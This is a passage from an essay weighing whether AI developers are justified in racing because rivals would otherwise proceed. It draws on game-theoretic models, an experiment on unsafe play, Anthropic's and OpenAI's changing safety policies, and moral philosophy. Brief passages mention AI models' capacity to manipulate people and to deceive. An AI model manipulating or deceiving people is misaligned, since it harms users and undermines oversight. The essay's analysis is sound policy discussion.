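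The same week, OpenAI revised its rules for handling dangerous models. It had ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk" but would now consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable safeguards. A new clause also let it adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI also stopped testing models before release for their ability to manipulate people. One outside researcher defended that change because this ability is hard to test in advance. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was glad to see the rules updated.

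OpenAI became somewhat more open in May 2025, when it launched a web page for publishing some of its safety test results. The events of April 2025 suggest that competition weakened some safety practices at one company. To show a race to the bottom, we would also need to know whether its rivals cut their own testing in response.

### An experiment with 338 players

An experiment can record every choice and what each player knew when making it. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, and 340 of them finished. The main statistical analysis covers 338 players.

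Each player ran a company racing against one other company. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, and players who tied split it.

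A player who won or tied the race after making unsafe choices faced a private risk of a setback that wiped out all their earnings from it. That risk was the share of rounds the player had played unsafely, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A player in the 60 percent group who chose unsafe development in half the rounds therefore faced a 30 percent risk.

Only the two higher-risk groups faced the dilemma described earlier. Two safe players could each expect about 59 points. Two players who were always unsafe could each expect about 61 points when the maximum risk was 10 percent, but only 27 when it was 60 percent and 7 when it was 90 percent.

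Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered two main predictions. They expected players to be safer when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and players' general appetite for risk, measured in a separate task, to predict unsafe choices. The data supported neither. Unsafe play was almost equally common in the 60 and 90 percent groups, even though players could expect to lose much more from it at the higher risk.

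The researchers added the 10 percent group later, after seeing that players weren't behaving as their original model predicted. Its results are hard to interpret because the paper reports them inconsistently. A figure caption reports significantly more unsafe play in the two higher-risk groups than in the 10 percent group, but the regression estimates show less, and those differences aren't significant.

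The main finding came from exploratory analysis, which looks for patterns nobody predicted in advance. A player's odds of choosing unsafe development were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model, after a rival made an unsafe choice. Players who began with an unsafe choice also tended to make more of them later, although this link was weaker.

The evidence that players who fall behind are more likely to choose unsafely is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Only one of the two fullest models shows a significant effect, and it barely meets the usual threshold (p = 0.048, against 0.05). That effect is for rounds after both players chose safely. Among players who had just chosen unsafely, the estimates suggest that those ahead were slightly more likely to do so again.

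Even the response to a rival narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057) in the type of analysis that the researchers had registered in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless overall than others. Fernández Domingos and Han also caution that these patterns don't establish cause, since each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race.

Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much more safely people would behave without one. Players also risked harm only to themselves, whereas a dangerous AI system could harm people who had no part in the race. Still, players responded more clearly to what their rival had just done than to a large change in their own risk. If AI developers behave similarly, one company's visible shortcut could lower safety more than warnings about the danger could raise it.

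### Conditions for a falling standard

Standards fell furthest where rivals competed for something that moves easily. A company can change its state of incorporation with a merger on paper, and it can book profits in Bermuda without moving any equipment. Moving a factory costs far more, so a government can keep a somewhat stricter pollution rule without losing all its industry.

It also matters who bears the harm. Revesz's state has some reason to stop because its own residents breathe the smoke, while a tax haven loses nothing when another country's revenue falls. Shareholders can sell when a company adopts bad rules, but only if they can see what the rules do. Most people an unsafe AI system might harm have no similar way to push back, and customers can't easily tell whether a developer tested its model for six days or six months.

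Where a rule applies can matter as much as how strict it is. California's exhaust limits applied where a car was sold rather than where it was built, and the global minimum tax applies to a multinational's profits even when they are booked in a tax haven. Companies can't easily escape either rule by moving, so competitors that would have undercut the standard have a reason to meet it. AI developers can switch countries more easily than carmakers can move factories, but they still want customers in large markets. The European Union's AI Act takes advantage of this by applying to developers that sell there, wherever they are based.

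## What does a competitor lose by withdrawing, and what do rivals replace?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety framework introduced in September 2023, committed the company to pause developing and releasing new models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that the company saw little point in binding itself alone "if competitors are blazing ahead."

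Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused to improve its safety measures while others carried on without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Responsible developers would also lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

This argument is partly about how rivals would respond, and simple arithmetic shows how much they would have to do for a withdrawal to backfire.

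### How much replacement is too much?

Suppose each unit of developer A's effort does harm a, and each unit of its rivals' effort does harm b. The harm could be accidents or a small increase in the chance of a catastrophe. Let r be the replacement rate, the share of A's withdrawn effort that rivals make up. If A withdraws 100 units, the harm it does falls by 100a and the harm its rivals do rises by 100rb, so total harm falls only if r is less than a/b.

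If a competitor's work is half as harmful as its rivals', withdrawing reduces harm as long as rivals replace less than half of that work. If its work is only a tenth as harmful, withdrawing increases harm once rivals replace more than a tenth. If its work is just as harmful, withdrawing helps unless rivals replace all of it.

For the ceding-ground argument to work through effort alone, rivals must speed up because A has left. If they continue exactly as before, r is zero, and total harm falls by the full amount A was contributing.

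### A contest and a market

How much they speed up depends on what they are competing for. In a Tullock contest, whose formula Polborn's model also uses, each party's chance of winning a prize equals its share of the total effort. If a party spends x and the others together spend Y, its expected gain is Vx/(x + Y) − x, where V is the value of the prize. One more dollar of spending adds VY/(x + Y)² to its expected winnings, so it does best to keep spending until that figure drops to one dollar. With n equal parties, each ends up spending (n−1)V/n².

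If three companies compete for a prize worth $36 billion, each spends $8 billion. When one leaves, an extra dollar from either of the others brings in about $1.13, so both spend more. They stop at $9 billion each, where an extra dollar again brings in exactly a dollar. Together they replace $2 billion, or 25 percent, of the $8 billion withdrawn.

Rivals replace much more in a Cournot market, a standard model in which firms selling the same product each decide how much to make, and the price falls as total output rises. If the price is D minus total output and each unit costs c to make, n equal firms each produce (D − c)/(n + 1). If D is $12, c is zero and output is measured in millions, three firms each make 3 million units and sell them at $3. If one firm leaves and the others don't react, the price rises to $6. The higher price makes extra sales attractive, so each remaining firm expands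 to 4 million units. Together they replace 2 million of the 3 million units withdrawn, or 67 percent.

Suppose A's work does 1 unit of harm for each unit of effort or output and its rivals' does 2, so that a/b is one half. A's withdrawal then helps in the contest and does damage in the market:

| | Each of three | Each of two | Replaced | Harm before | Harm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tullock contest ($ billion) | 8 | 9 | 25% | 40 | 36 |
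| Cournot market (million units) | 3 | 4 | 67% | 15 | 16 |

The difference arises because customers still want the product after a company leaves the market. When a company leaves the contest, the prize stays the same size, and each remaining company's chance of winning it has already risen from a third to a half without any extra spending.

AI development has features of both. Companies sell access to today's models, and if one closed, most of its customers would probably move to another. The companies are also competing to be the first to build much more powerful systems, which is closer to a contest. Income from customers who switch can help a rival in that contest by paying for its research.

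The number of competitors matters as much as the type of competition:

| Equal parties before one leaves | Replaced in a Tullock contest | Replaced in a Cournot market |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −100% | 50% |
| 3 | 25% | 67% |
| 4 | 56% | 75% |
| 5 | 69% | 80% |
| 10 | 88% | 90% |

In both models, a company that leaves a crowded field changes the total very little. When a/b is one half, leaving a Tullock contest helps if there are three parties but makes things worse if there are four.

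The negative figure in the first row is for a two-party contest that ends when one party leaves. The remaining party will win with any effort at all, so it has almost no reason to hurry. Its spending drops from $9 billion to nearly nothing, and so does the harm, however careless that party is.

A real company left without a rival would still want its profits early, and a newcomer might enter. If the newcomer were as large as the company that left, the replacement rate would be 100 percent. But the two-party case shows that a withdrawal can slow rivals down. In Gan's model of three AI labs, when one lab slows, the other two slow as well, which makes the replacement rate negative.

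Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewriting of Anthropic's policy, expects the opposite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he predicts that some companies not far behind the leaders would see a pause by one developer as an opportunity rather than a warning. He thinks it would galvanise them and probably help them raise money and recruit. He doesn't name the companies, and he works for one of their competitors. Still, neither simple model includes the extra money a rival might raise. Investors who would have backed A may back B instead, and B can then do more than it could have afforded before.

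### What the formula leaves out

The formula adds up harm from everyone's effort, but if the greatest danger comes from whichever system is first, it also matters who wins. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Suppose A's AI would cause one 10 percent of the time, and each of its two rivals' AIs would do so 20 percent of the time. If all three are equally likely to win, the chance of disaster is 16.7 percent. If A leaves, it rises to 20 percent, even though total spending in the contest falls by a quarter.

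But that calculation assumes the rivals stay as careless as before. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, fewer teams can make each one more careful. With enmity at 1, µ at 1.5 and nobody knowing any team's capability, going from three teams to two raises each team's safety level from 0.5 to 0.75. In the example above, A's exit would reduce the danger if it led the rivals to cut their own risk from 20 percent to below 16.7 percent.

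A company that withdraws also loses some of its ability to study the most advanced models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks this matters much more than it used to. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models then weren't capable of significant deception or cyberattacks, and researchers could learn little from them about those dangers. It describes current models as an almost endless "gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

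If he is right about current models, a company that stopped training new ones today would still have plenty to work on. Its research would gradually lose relevance as rivals' systems developed problems that its own didn't have. But studying frontier models doesn't always require building them. Anthropic invited METR, the testing organisation, to review its internal data and interview its staff, and Anthropic has since begun working with outside evaluators who have employee-like access. Safety researchers at a company that had stopped training models could do similar work, but only if other developers gave them access.

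Researchers who want to build frontier systems might leave a company that stopped building them. If they joined its rivals, they would raise the replacement rate, but they might also make those rivals more careful, which would lower b. Which effect is larger would depend on who left and how much say they had in their new jobs.

Developers influence official standards partly because lawmakers borrow what companies already do. Karnofsky reports that the policymakers he has dealt with care enormously about which safety practices are feasible without unduly slowing the industry. A company at the frontier can show that a practice is feasible by adopting it, but once it withdraws, it can only argue for the practice.

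A competitor that stays in the race may not use its voice well. The physicist Max Tegmark, in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), blames the AI companies for the race. He argues that it might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, largely accept Anthropic's account of the problem, but argue that a company that believes only regulation can solve it should campaign harder for regulation than Anthropic was.

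Withdrawing might itself persuade people that the danger is real. Williams and Freund think a pause by Anthropic would have been a credible signal and could have led others to act. Karnofsky thinks that in the political climate of early 2026 it would have made Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist". They disagree mainly about whether outsiders would have believed the warning.

Karnofsky's doubts rest on what he calls a grey zone, in which a developer can no longer show that its models are safe but can't yet show that they are dangerous. Anthropic's testing for biological weapons risk is an example. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't make a strong case that the risk is low. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. If Anthropic had paused at that point, it would have been asking the public to believe in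 a danger it couldn't demonstrate. Karnofsky accepts that a pause by one company might be right if the evidence becomes clearer.

### Does a careful developer pull the others up?

Anthropic justifies taking part both by what it would lose by leaving and by the claim that its presence makes its rivals safer, an effect Amodei calls a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many people join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Almost without fail, he writes, once a few candidates have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He sees similar effects at times among customers and in the media. Rivals can also adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

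The strategy works better for the leading company, but Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Anthropic therefore has to raise its rivals' standards by more than it speeds them up. He believes its record shows that it has.

The strongest evidence that a company can raise its rivals' standards is the spread of safety measures. Anthropic (2026) notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within a few months of its own. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with frameworks, and they say the frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Some companies have also introduced biological weapons filters similar to Anthropic's. These filters are better evidence than the frameworks because they require continuing work and sometimes block legitimate customers.

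The same record has other explanations. Before he joined Anthropic, Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop and pitch the idea of these frameworks. Rivals may have picked it up from outsiders as well as from Anthropic, and a company that built no models might have helped to spread it. *Two Anthropics*, an essay from August 2026, suggests that shared regulatory pressure could also have led companies to adopt similar frameworks. The speed of the first adoptions fits Amodei's account, but it would also make sense if several companies were already considering the idea.

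Later adoption was slower. Steven Adler points out in *Don't rely on a race to the top* (2025) that Meta published its framework 17 months after Anthropic. He accepts that competition leads to some safety improvements, especially when customers notice a fault and complain. But he argues that a race to the top can't make every developer safe enough, and that one careless developer could cause a catastrophe. He would add legal minimum standards.

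Companies that have a framework also don't always keep to it. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety policies, found in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that companies tend not to keep commitments that conflict with releasing a model. Anthropic itself gave up its pledge to pause, which would have been the most expensive part of its framework to honour. It kept its existing safeguards, and Williams and Freund think it is better to be honest about a promise than to leave one in place that nobody will carry out. But they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to loosen their own commitments without adding the public risk reports that Anthropic introduced at the same time. If one company's example influences others in the way Amodei describes, it can lower standards as well as raise them.

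Karnofsky has changed his view of how companies raise each other's standards. He once hoped they would compete over the wording of their policies. He now thinks that committed staff at some companies do good work, and that other companies then feel pressure to match the visible parts of it. That would explain why published frameworks spread faster than less visible precautions. It also means the public record probably makes rivals look more alike than they are.

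The critics' most serious complaint is about the harm of staying in the contest. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence in order to race to the top, and leads others to do both. He considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, so he doesn't think they justify the racing. He also questions the recruitment argument. Candidates may praise a practice because they think it will help them get hired at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about how much candidates care about the practice.

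Anthropic's record can't validate its strategy unless we can estimate how much later today's models would have appeared without the company. That is much harder than counting safety frameworks and filters. The evidence supports a modest version of Amodei's claim, that rivals copy visible safety practices that aren't too burdensome. It doesn't show that the copying has outweighed the acceleration of AI development.

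### Leaving, slowing down and following

Most of these losses come from leaving altogether, but a company can hold back without leaving. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model. The delay will last at least six weeks, until January, and longer if the company isn't satisfied with its progress on safety, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026). More than 100 technical employees are moving from frontier work to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to help improve later ones, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

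Anthropic's existing models stay on sale during the delay, so the company keeps its customers and most of its influence. The employees it moves to safety work aren't available for rivals to hire. Anthropic can end the delay whenever it likes, unlike the pledge it dropped in February.

Amodei calls six weeks substantial, because only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months. METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, Anthropic makes about as much progress in six weeks as it did in twelve weeks the year before, but it could also take a six-week break every year and still advance much faster than it used to. The company's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, although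 one day's trading can't isolate the effect of the delay.

The Tullock contest gives a rough idea of what slowing down achieves. Suppose one of the three companies cuts its spending from $8 billion to $4 billion, and its rivals are sure it won't reverse the cut. Each rival then raises its spending to about $8.7 billion.

| A's choice | A's spending | Share replaced | Total harm | A's chance of winning |
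|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full effort | $8 billion | none withdrawn | 40 | 33% |
| Half effort | $4 billion | 34% | 38.7 | 19% |
| Exit | 0 | 25% | 36 | 0% |

If A halves its effort, harm falls by about a third as much as it would if A left, and A keeps more than half of its chance of winning. Rivals replace a larger share of the lost effort than they would after an exit because they still have to beat A. In the Cournot market, they replace 67 percent of whatever A cuts, so slowing down also increases total harm there if A's work is half as harmful as theirs.

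A developer could also stay near the frontier without trying to lead it. Amodei accepts that the race to the top works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in front, and Mowshowitz uses this admission against him. A company a few months behind would still have advanced models to study and sell, and it could hire good researchers and publish its methods without extending the frontier itself.

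A company that withdraws might have less success in calling for everyone to slow down. Karnofsky argues that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw, since rivals can dismiss a trailing company's proposal as an attempt to avoid losing. But a leader's proposal also attracts suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei was calling for a slower race while his company was winning it, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all.

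In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when everyone's capability is public, the leader takes more risks as its lead shrinks. A careful company just behind a careless one could therefore make it more careless. The follower would do less damage if the leader could see that it wasn't trying to overtake, but that is hard to prove when a single new AI model can take the lead.

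## Does "someone else will do it anyway" justify taking part?

When a company leaves a race, its rivals may replace only part of its work, but a person who turns down a job often leaves no gap because the employer hires the next candidate. Bernard Williams built a well-known example around a job offer of this kind in *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973).

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. His health is poor, he has small children, and he can't find work. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes these weapons. The older chemist answers that the research will continue without George, and the job will go to someone without his scruples, who would probably push the research harder. He wants George to take the job partly because this other candidate alarms him.

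This is the ceding-ground argument applied to one job. In George's case we know its premises are true, so the only question is whether he should therefore take the job.

A consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, concludes that George should take the job, because his family will be better off and the weapons research will go more slowly. George may feel terrible about it, but if taking the job is best, a consequentialist has to treat his guilt as a mistake and give it little weight.

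Williams thinks this answer is wrong because it makes George as responsible for what the other chemist would do as for what he does himself. George may have built his life around opposing these weapons, yet he would have to set that aside because a stranger has the opposite aims. If the stranger were lazier, George might be free to refuse. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity, meaning the connection between his actions and his deepest convictions.

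Williams doesn't think refusal is always right. In his other example, soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers, and their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim, a visiting botanist, shoots one himself. Williams supposes that Jim probably should. One difference he raises is that the villagers are real people standing in front of Jim, whereas George's victims are hypothetical. Most of the people a future AI system might harm are more like George's victims.

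### Counting only the difference you make

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) applies the consequentialist's reasoning to careers. If a charity doctor saves ten lives a week and her replacement would save nine, she saves one extra life a week by taking the job. Harm can be counted the same way. An engineer at a petrochemical company adds nothing to its emissions if her replacement would have done identical work, and if she gives much of her salary to good charities, she helps people who otherwise wouldn't have been helped. MacAskill concludes that a lucrative but controversial job is often the better choice for someone who wants to do good.

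He accepts, for the sake of argument, that George has a strong reason to refuse. But many people have no deep commitment against the work they are considering, and others have a commitment that rests on a mistake. A climate campaigner who hates oil companies might do more for the climate by working for one and giving away their salary. Friedrich Engels worked for a capitalist firm, in a job he hated, to pay for Karl Marx's research.

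MacAskill also discusses Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. Schindler deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than another manager would have. George, too, would do good in the laboratory mainly by being worse at the job than his rival. An AI company near the front of a race can't easily make this argument, because it has to be good at the work to stay there. It has to show that its extra care outweighs the harm of speeding up the race.

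The effect of turning down a job is also harder to estimate than it looks, because one replacement sets off others, as Todd (2012) points out in *Which ethical careers make a difference*. Suppose an engineer turns down a job at developer A, which then hires someone from developer B, which hires a university lecturer. Both developers have filled their jobs, but the university has lost a lecturer. Alternatively, B might fail to fill its vacancy, which would slow AI development slightly. Comparing the engineer only with the person hired in her place misses both effects.

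80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that MacAskill and Todd helped to found, did much to popularise this reasoning but later played it down. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), it advises readers to ask an employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them. It adds that anyone who wants to be confident that a job has little impact because of replaceability needs a much more detailed analysis.

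Governments make the same claim about arms exports. Christensen's *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes* cites the former British foreign secretary Philip Hammond as an example, and argues that such sales do harm the regimes' victims. Even if another seller would replace the first, it may charge more or deliver later, and a few months without weapons can matter a great deal to the people they would be used against.

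### What if everyone said it?

Jonathan Glover examined this argument in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). He distinguished the claim that an act makes very little difference from the claim that it makes none.

Glover counters the first claim by imagining 100 armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, and each bandit leaves believing he has harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover argues that where harm comes in degrees, each person is responsible for a fraction of it. By this reasoning, an AI company can't dismiss the risk it adds just because its share is small.

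This doesn't answer George's older friend, who says that someone else would add the same share. Glover doubts that it helps to ask what would happen if every chemist took such work. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he argues that a fair version of the question has to include the relevant facts. The question then becomes what would happen if every chemist took weapons work whenever an equally good chemist would otherwise take it, and the answer is the same as before. Leaving the facts out can be disastrous. For example, a country that disarms because the world would be better if every country did so may be destroyed if no other country disarms.

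But one of those facts depends on how many people use the argument. Suppose five chemists are qualified for the job, all five would rather the post stayed empty, and each would take it only because one of the others would. The first to get an offer accepts. She is right that someone else would have taken it, but only because the other four think as she does. If each expected the others to refuse, all five would refuse. This is a stag hunt, and "someone else will do it" is true in only one of its two equilibria. If even one chemist wants the job, the equilibrium in which everyone refuses disappears, and George has such a rival in Williams's example.

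Glover puts more weight on side effects. George could look for more useful research, which the other candidate probably wouldn't do. A refusal on principle may also lower colleagues' opinion of weapons work, and each refusal can encourage the next. Glover admits that an obscure scientist with a large family to support might still do better to take the job. Williams doubts that George's choice would influence anyone, because George's position isn't public enough.

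Rivals, investors and governments all watch what a leading AI company does, so side effects should count for much more in its case than in George's. The dispute over a pause by Anthropic showed that these effects could favour either taking part or staying out.

Fairness is another reason to refuse. Glover thinks it is unfair to stop helping to push a car, because the others then have to push harder, but not unfair to stay home on election day when your party will win anyway. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019), a set of lecture notes on his paper, objects that failing to do your part can be unfair even if it burdens nobody. On either view, it would be unfair for a company in an AI race to speed ahead while others hold back, because this makes holding back harder for them.

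### Doing harm and letting it happen

Many people would refuse George's job whatever the side effects. Glover names their view after the writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that a brave person can let lies dominate the world but refuse to take part in them. Glover replies that other people will probably suffer so that such a person can avoid taking part in wrongdoing. He also thinks we admire people who hold this view and too quickly assume their choices are right.

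The view relies on a moral difference between doing harm and allowing it. That difference could determine whether A should stay in the race in the earlier example of three developers, where A's AI is half as likely as its rivals' to cause a disaster. By staying, A lowers the overall chance of disaster from 20 to 16.7 percent, but 3.3 of those 16.7 percentage points are the chance that A itself causes one. If A considers causing a disaster more than twice as bad as failing to prevent one, it should leave.

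The same weighting raises the share of a company's work that rivals would have to replace to justify staying in. If the harm a company does itself counts double, a company whose work is half as harmful as its rivals' does better to withdraw unless they would replace all of it. Without the weighting, it does better to withdraw only if they would replace less than half.

Williams doubts that the distinction between acting and not acting can settle hard cases. He gives more weight to whose project the harm belongs to. If Jim refuses, the soldiers kill the villagers in pursuit of their own aims, and it would be misleading to say that Jim acts through them.

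A separate worry is that a person can be complicit in a wrong without making any difference to it. The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people who knowingly join in a shared wrong are accountable for what the group does. One of his cases is the 1945 bombing of Dresden, in which so many aircraft took part that no single crew changed the result. On this view, George would share responsibility for the laboratory's weapons even if his slow work meant fewer were made, though the good he did might still justify taking the job.

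Being the lesser evil can justify taking part. *The Morality of Substitution Intervention* takes seriously an argument by British politicians that arming Saudi Arabia can be permissible, even laudable. MacAskill usefully suggests judging such claims by what the potential victims would want if they were well informed. The villagers, for example, beg Jim to accept. MacAskill thinks the world's poorest people would want the altruistic engineer to take the petrochemical job, since his taking it leaves none of them worse off.

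The case weakens when taking part changes who gets hurt. A trader who speculates on wheat may do less damage than her replacement would but hurt different people, who would have been better off if she had stayed out. If she does at least as much harm as her replacement would, MacAskill requires the benefits to be much larger than the harm. An AI company that speeds up the field while making it more careful is in a similar position, because some of the people it endangers might have been safe with slower, slightly more careless companies.

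### When rivals think alike

So far, A has treated its rivals' choices as fixed, or as something its own example might influence. It could also treat its own choice as evidence about theirs. In a 1983 column in *Scientific American*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that equally rational players facing the same problem should reach the same answer, so they can ignore the outcomes in which they choose differently. In a prisoner's dilemma, that leaves mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and both players do better if they cooperate. He called this reasoning superrationality.

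Hofstadter asked twenty acquaintances to make a single choice, to cooperate or defect, that would apply in a prisoner's dilemma against each of the others. Everyone would have earned $57 if all had cooperated and $19 if all had defected. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each.

The argument is more persuasive if A's rival is an exact copy of A. The copy will make the same choice as A, so in the first table of payoffs A gets 3 if it is careful and 2 if it rushes. Under evidential decision theory, A should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out, so it should be careful. Under causal decision theory, only what an act causes matters. A's choice can't change what the copy does, and rushing gets A 1 more whatever the copy does, so A should rush. Yet if both follow causal decision theory, they get 2 each instead of 3.

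Evidential decision theory can favour care even though real competitors aren't copies of each other. With these payoffs, it does so if A's being careful raises the probability that B is careful by more than 50 percentage points. If B is 80 percent likely to be careful when A is careful and 20 percent likely when A rushes, care is worth 2.6 to A and haste 2.4. If the figures are 70 and 30 percent, care is worth 2.4 and haste 2.6.

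Two companies meet that standard only if they decide in much the same way, from much the same considerations. Behaving alike isn't enough. If each rushes 95 percent of the time for unrelated reasons, they will make the same choice about 90 percent of the time, but knowing one company's choice wouldn't help predict the other's. AI companies share methods, former colleagues and a fear of one another, but they have different investors and different views of the danger.

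The ceding-ground argument also assumes that the rival, B, is less careful than A. If that is true, A's restraint is weak evidence that B will show any. But B may believe the same about A. In that case the two are more alike than either thinks, and at least one of them is wrong to think it is the more careful.

If B can see what A does before deciding, A's choice can also cause B's, and both theories take that into account. Historical evidence is then more useful than decision theory for working out how rivals respond to visible restraint.

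### When the excuse holds

"Someone else will do it" is strongest as a justification when a single worker would do less harm in a post than the next candidate, and the employer will certainly fill it. Even then, the worker has to be right about the next candidate. The Manhattan Project continued after the physicist Joseph Rotblat left, but work that continues after a refusal may not continue in exactly the same way.

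These conditions are harder for a company to meet. Williams warned that examples like his arbitrarily limit the choices available and leave out how the person got into the situation. George didn't found the laboratory, but an AI company may have helped start the race it now says it can't stop. It can also propose a joint limit, which George can't.

The excuse merely shifts blame when every participant points to the others and none would go on alone. It is also easy to abuse. A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog observes that people can feel wholly responsible for the good they do while responsibility for the harm feels shared. Pomona College (2021) raises the worry that people would use "it makes no difference" to rationalise terrible behaviour. Glover answers that a sound moral view may sometimes have to stay secret. A company that defends itself in public can't keep its defence secret,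 and less careful rivals can borrow it.

The argument also doesn't show that the work should happen, or that someone who takes part is justified in doing it as fast as the person they replaced. George could take the job, work slowly and campaign for a treaty to close the laboratory, although Glover warns that many people would think him a hypocrite.

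## What happened when one side held back first?

People who warn that restraint cedes ground are predicting that rivals will take the ground one side gives up. Governments and AI companies have several times held back while a rival was free to carry on, so we can compare this prediction with what the rivals did. It is harder to work out what the rivals would have done if the other side had not held back.

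### Biological weapons, 1969

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, which it had been developing since the Second World War. He ordered the stockpile destroyed and limited future research to defence. Three months later he added toxins to the ban. He asked for no concession in return, although he backed a British proposal for a treaty.

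The United States gave up little by renouncing biological weapons, because its nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack. It also had reasons to want nobody to have them. It is plausible, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology, that American planners feared hostile poorer countries would build them as a "poor man's atomic bomb". Secret American field trials had shown that germs could kill on a huge scale, so on this account Nixon was sending a misleading message that they had little military use.

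The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972, banning countries from developing, producing or stockpiling these weapons. The Soviet Union joined and became one of the treaty's three custodians. Its leaders then secretly broke the treaty and expanded their research, as Hoffman (2009) recounts in *The Dead Hand*. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise, and the whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

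The treaty provided for no inspections, so the monitoring lag (the time between a rival abandoning restraint and others discovering it) was long. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected the truth within a year, but the Soviet government blamed tainted meat. Inside evidence of the programme's scale came only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain.

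It's hard to say whether American restraint caused the Soviet expansion. The Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons since the 1920s, and new genetic techniques gave it a separate reason to expand. Many Soviet officials also assumed that the Americans were lying. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, has argued that the United States encouraged this belief by feeding Soviet intelligence false reports that the American programme was continuing. If he is right, the Soviets were partly trying to compete with an American programme that didn't exist.

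The treaty would probably not have come so soon without Nixon's decision. The United States did cede ground in biological weapons, since the Soviet Union ended up with a vast programme and it had none. But the United States still had its nuclear deterrent, and the Soviet Union is not known to have ever used its biological advantage against it.

### The supersonic airliner, 1971

In June 1963, President Kennedy committed the United States to building a supersonic airliner, the same week that Pan American took options on the British-French Concorde. Boeing's design was larger and faster than Concorde. Opponents objected to the cost, the sonic boom and possible damage to the atmosphere, while supporters warned that airlines would buy from Europe or the Soviet Union instead. Congress cut off funding in March 1971.

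Britain and France carried on with Concorde, and its development cost rose from an early estimate of about £160 million to more than £1 billion. Pan American and TWA dropped their options to buy the plane in January 1973, fuel prices jumped later that year, and the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, all with the two countries' national airlines, and the governments never recovered their investment. The Soviet Tu-144 carried passengers for less than a year.

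The United States wrote off roughly a billion dollars, and Boeing laid off thousands of workers in a region that was already in recession. But Boeing kept its lead in airliners with subsonic jets such as the 747. The European company Airbus later took much of the market from Boeing, also with subsonic jets.

We can be fairly confident that the United States lost little by withdrawing, since expensive fuel would have hurt Boeing's fuel-hungry aircraft as it hurt Concorde. However, Washington might have been slower to ban sonic booms over land if it had had its own airliner to sell, and that would have enlarged the market for everyone. The United States lost little mainly because the market turned out to be worth much less than the competitors had believed. Congress couldn't have been sure of that in 1971, and nobody can assume that advanced AI will also be worth much less than competitors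 believe.

### Osgood's small steps

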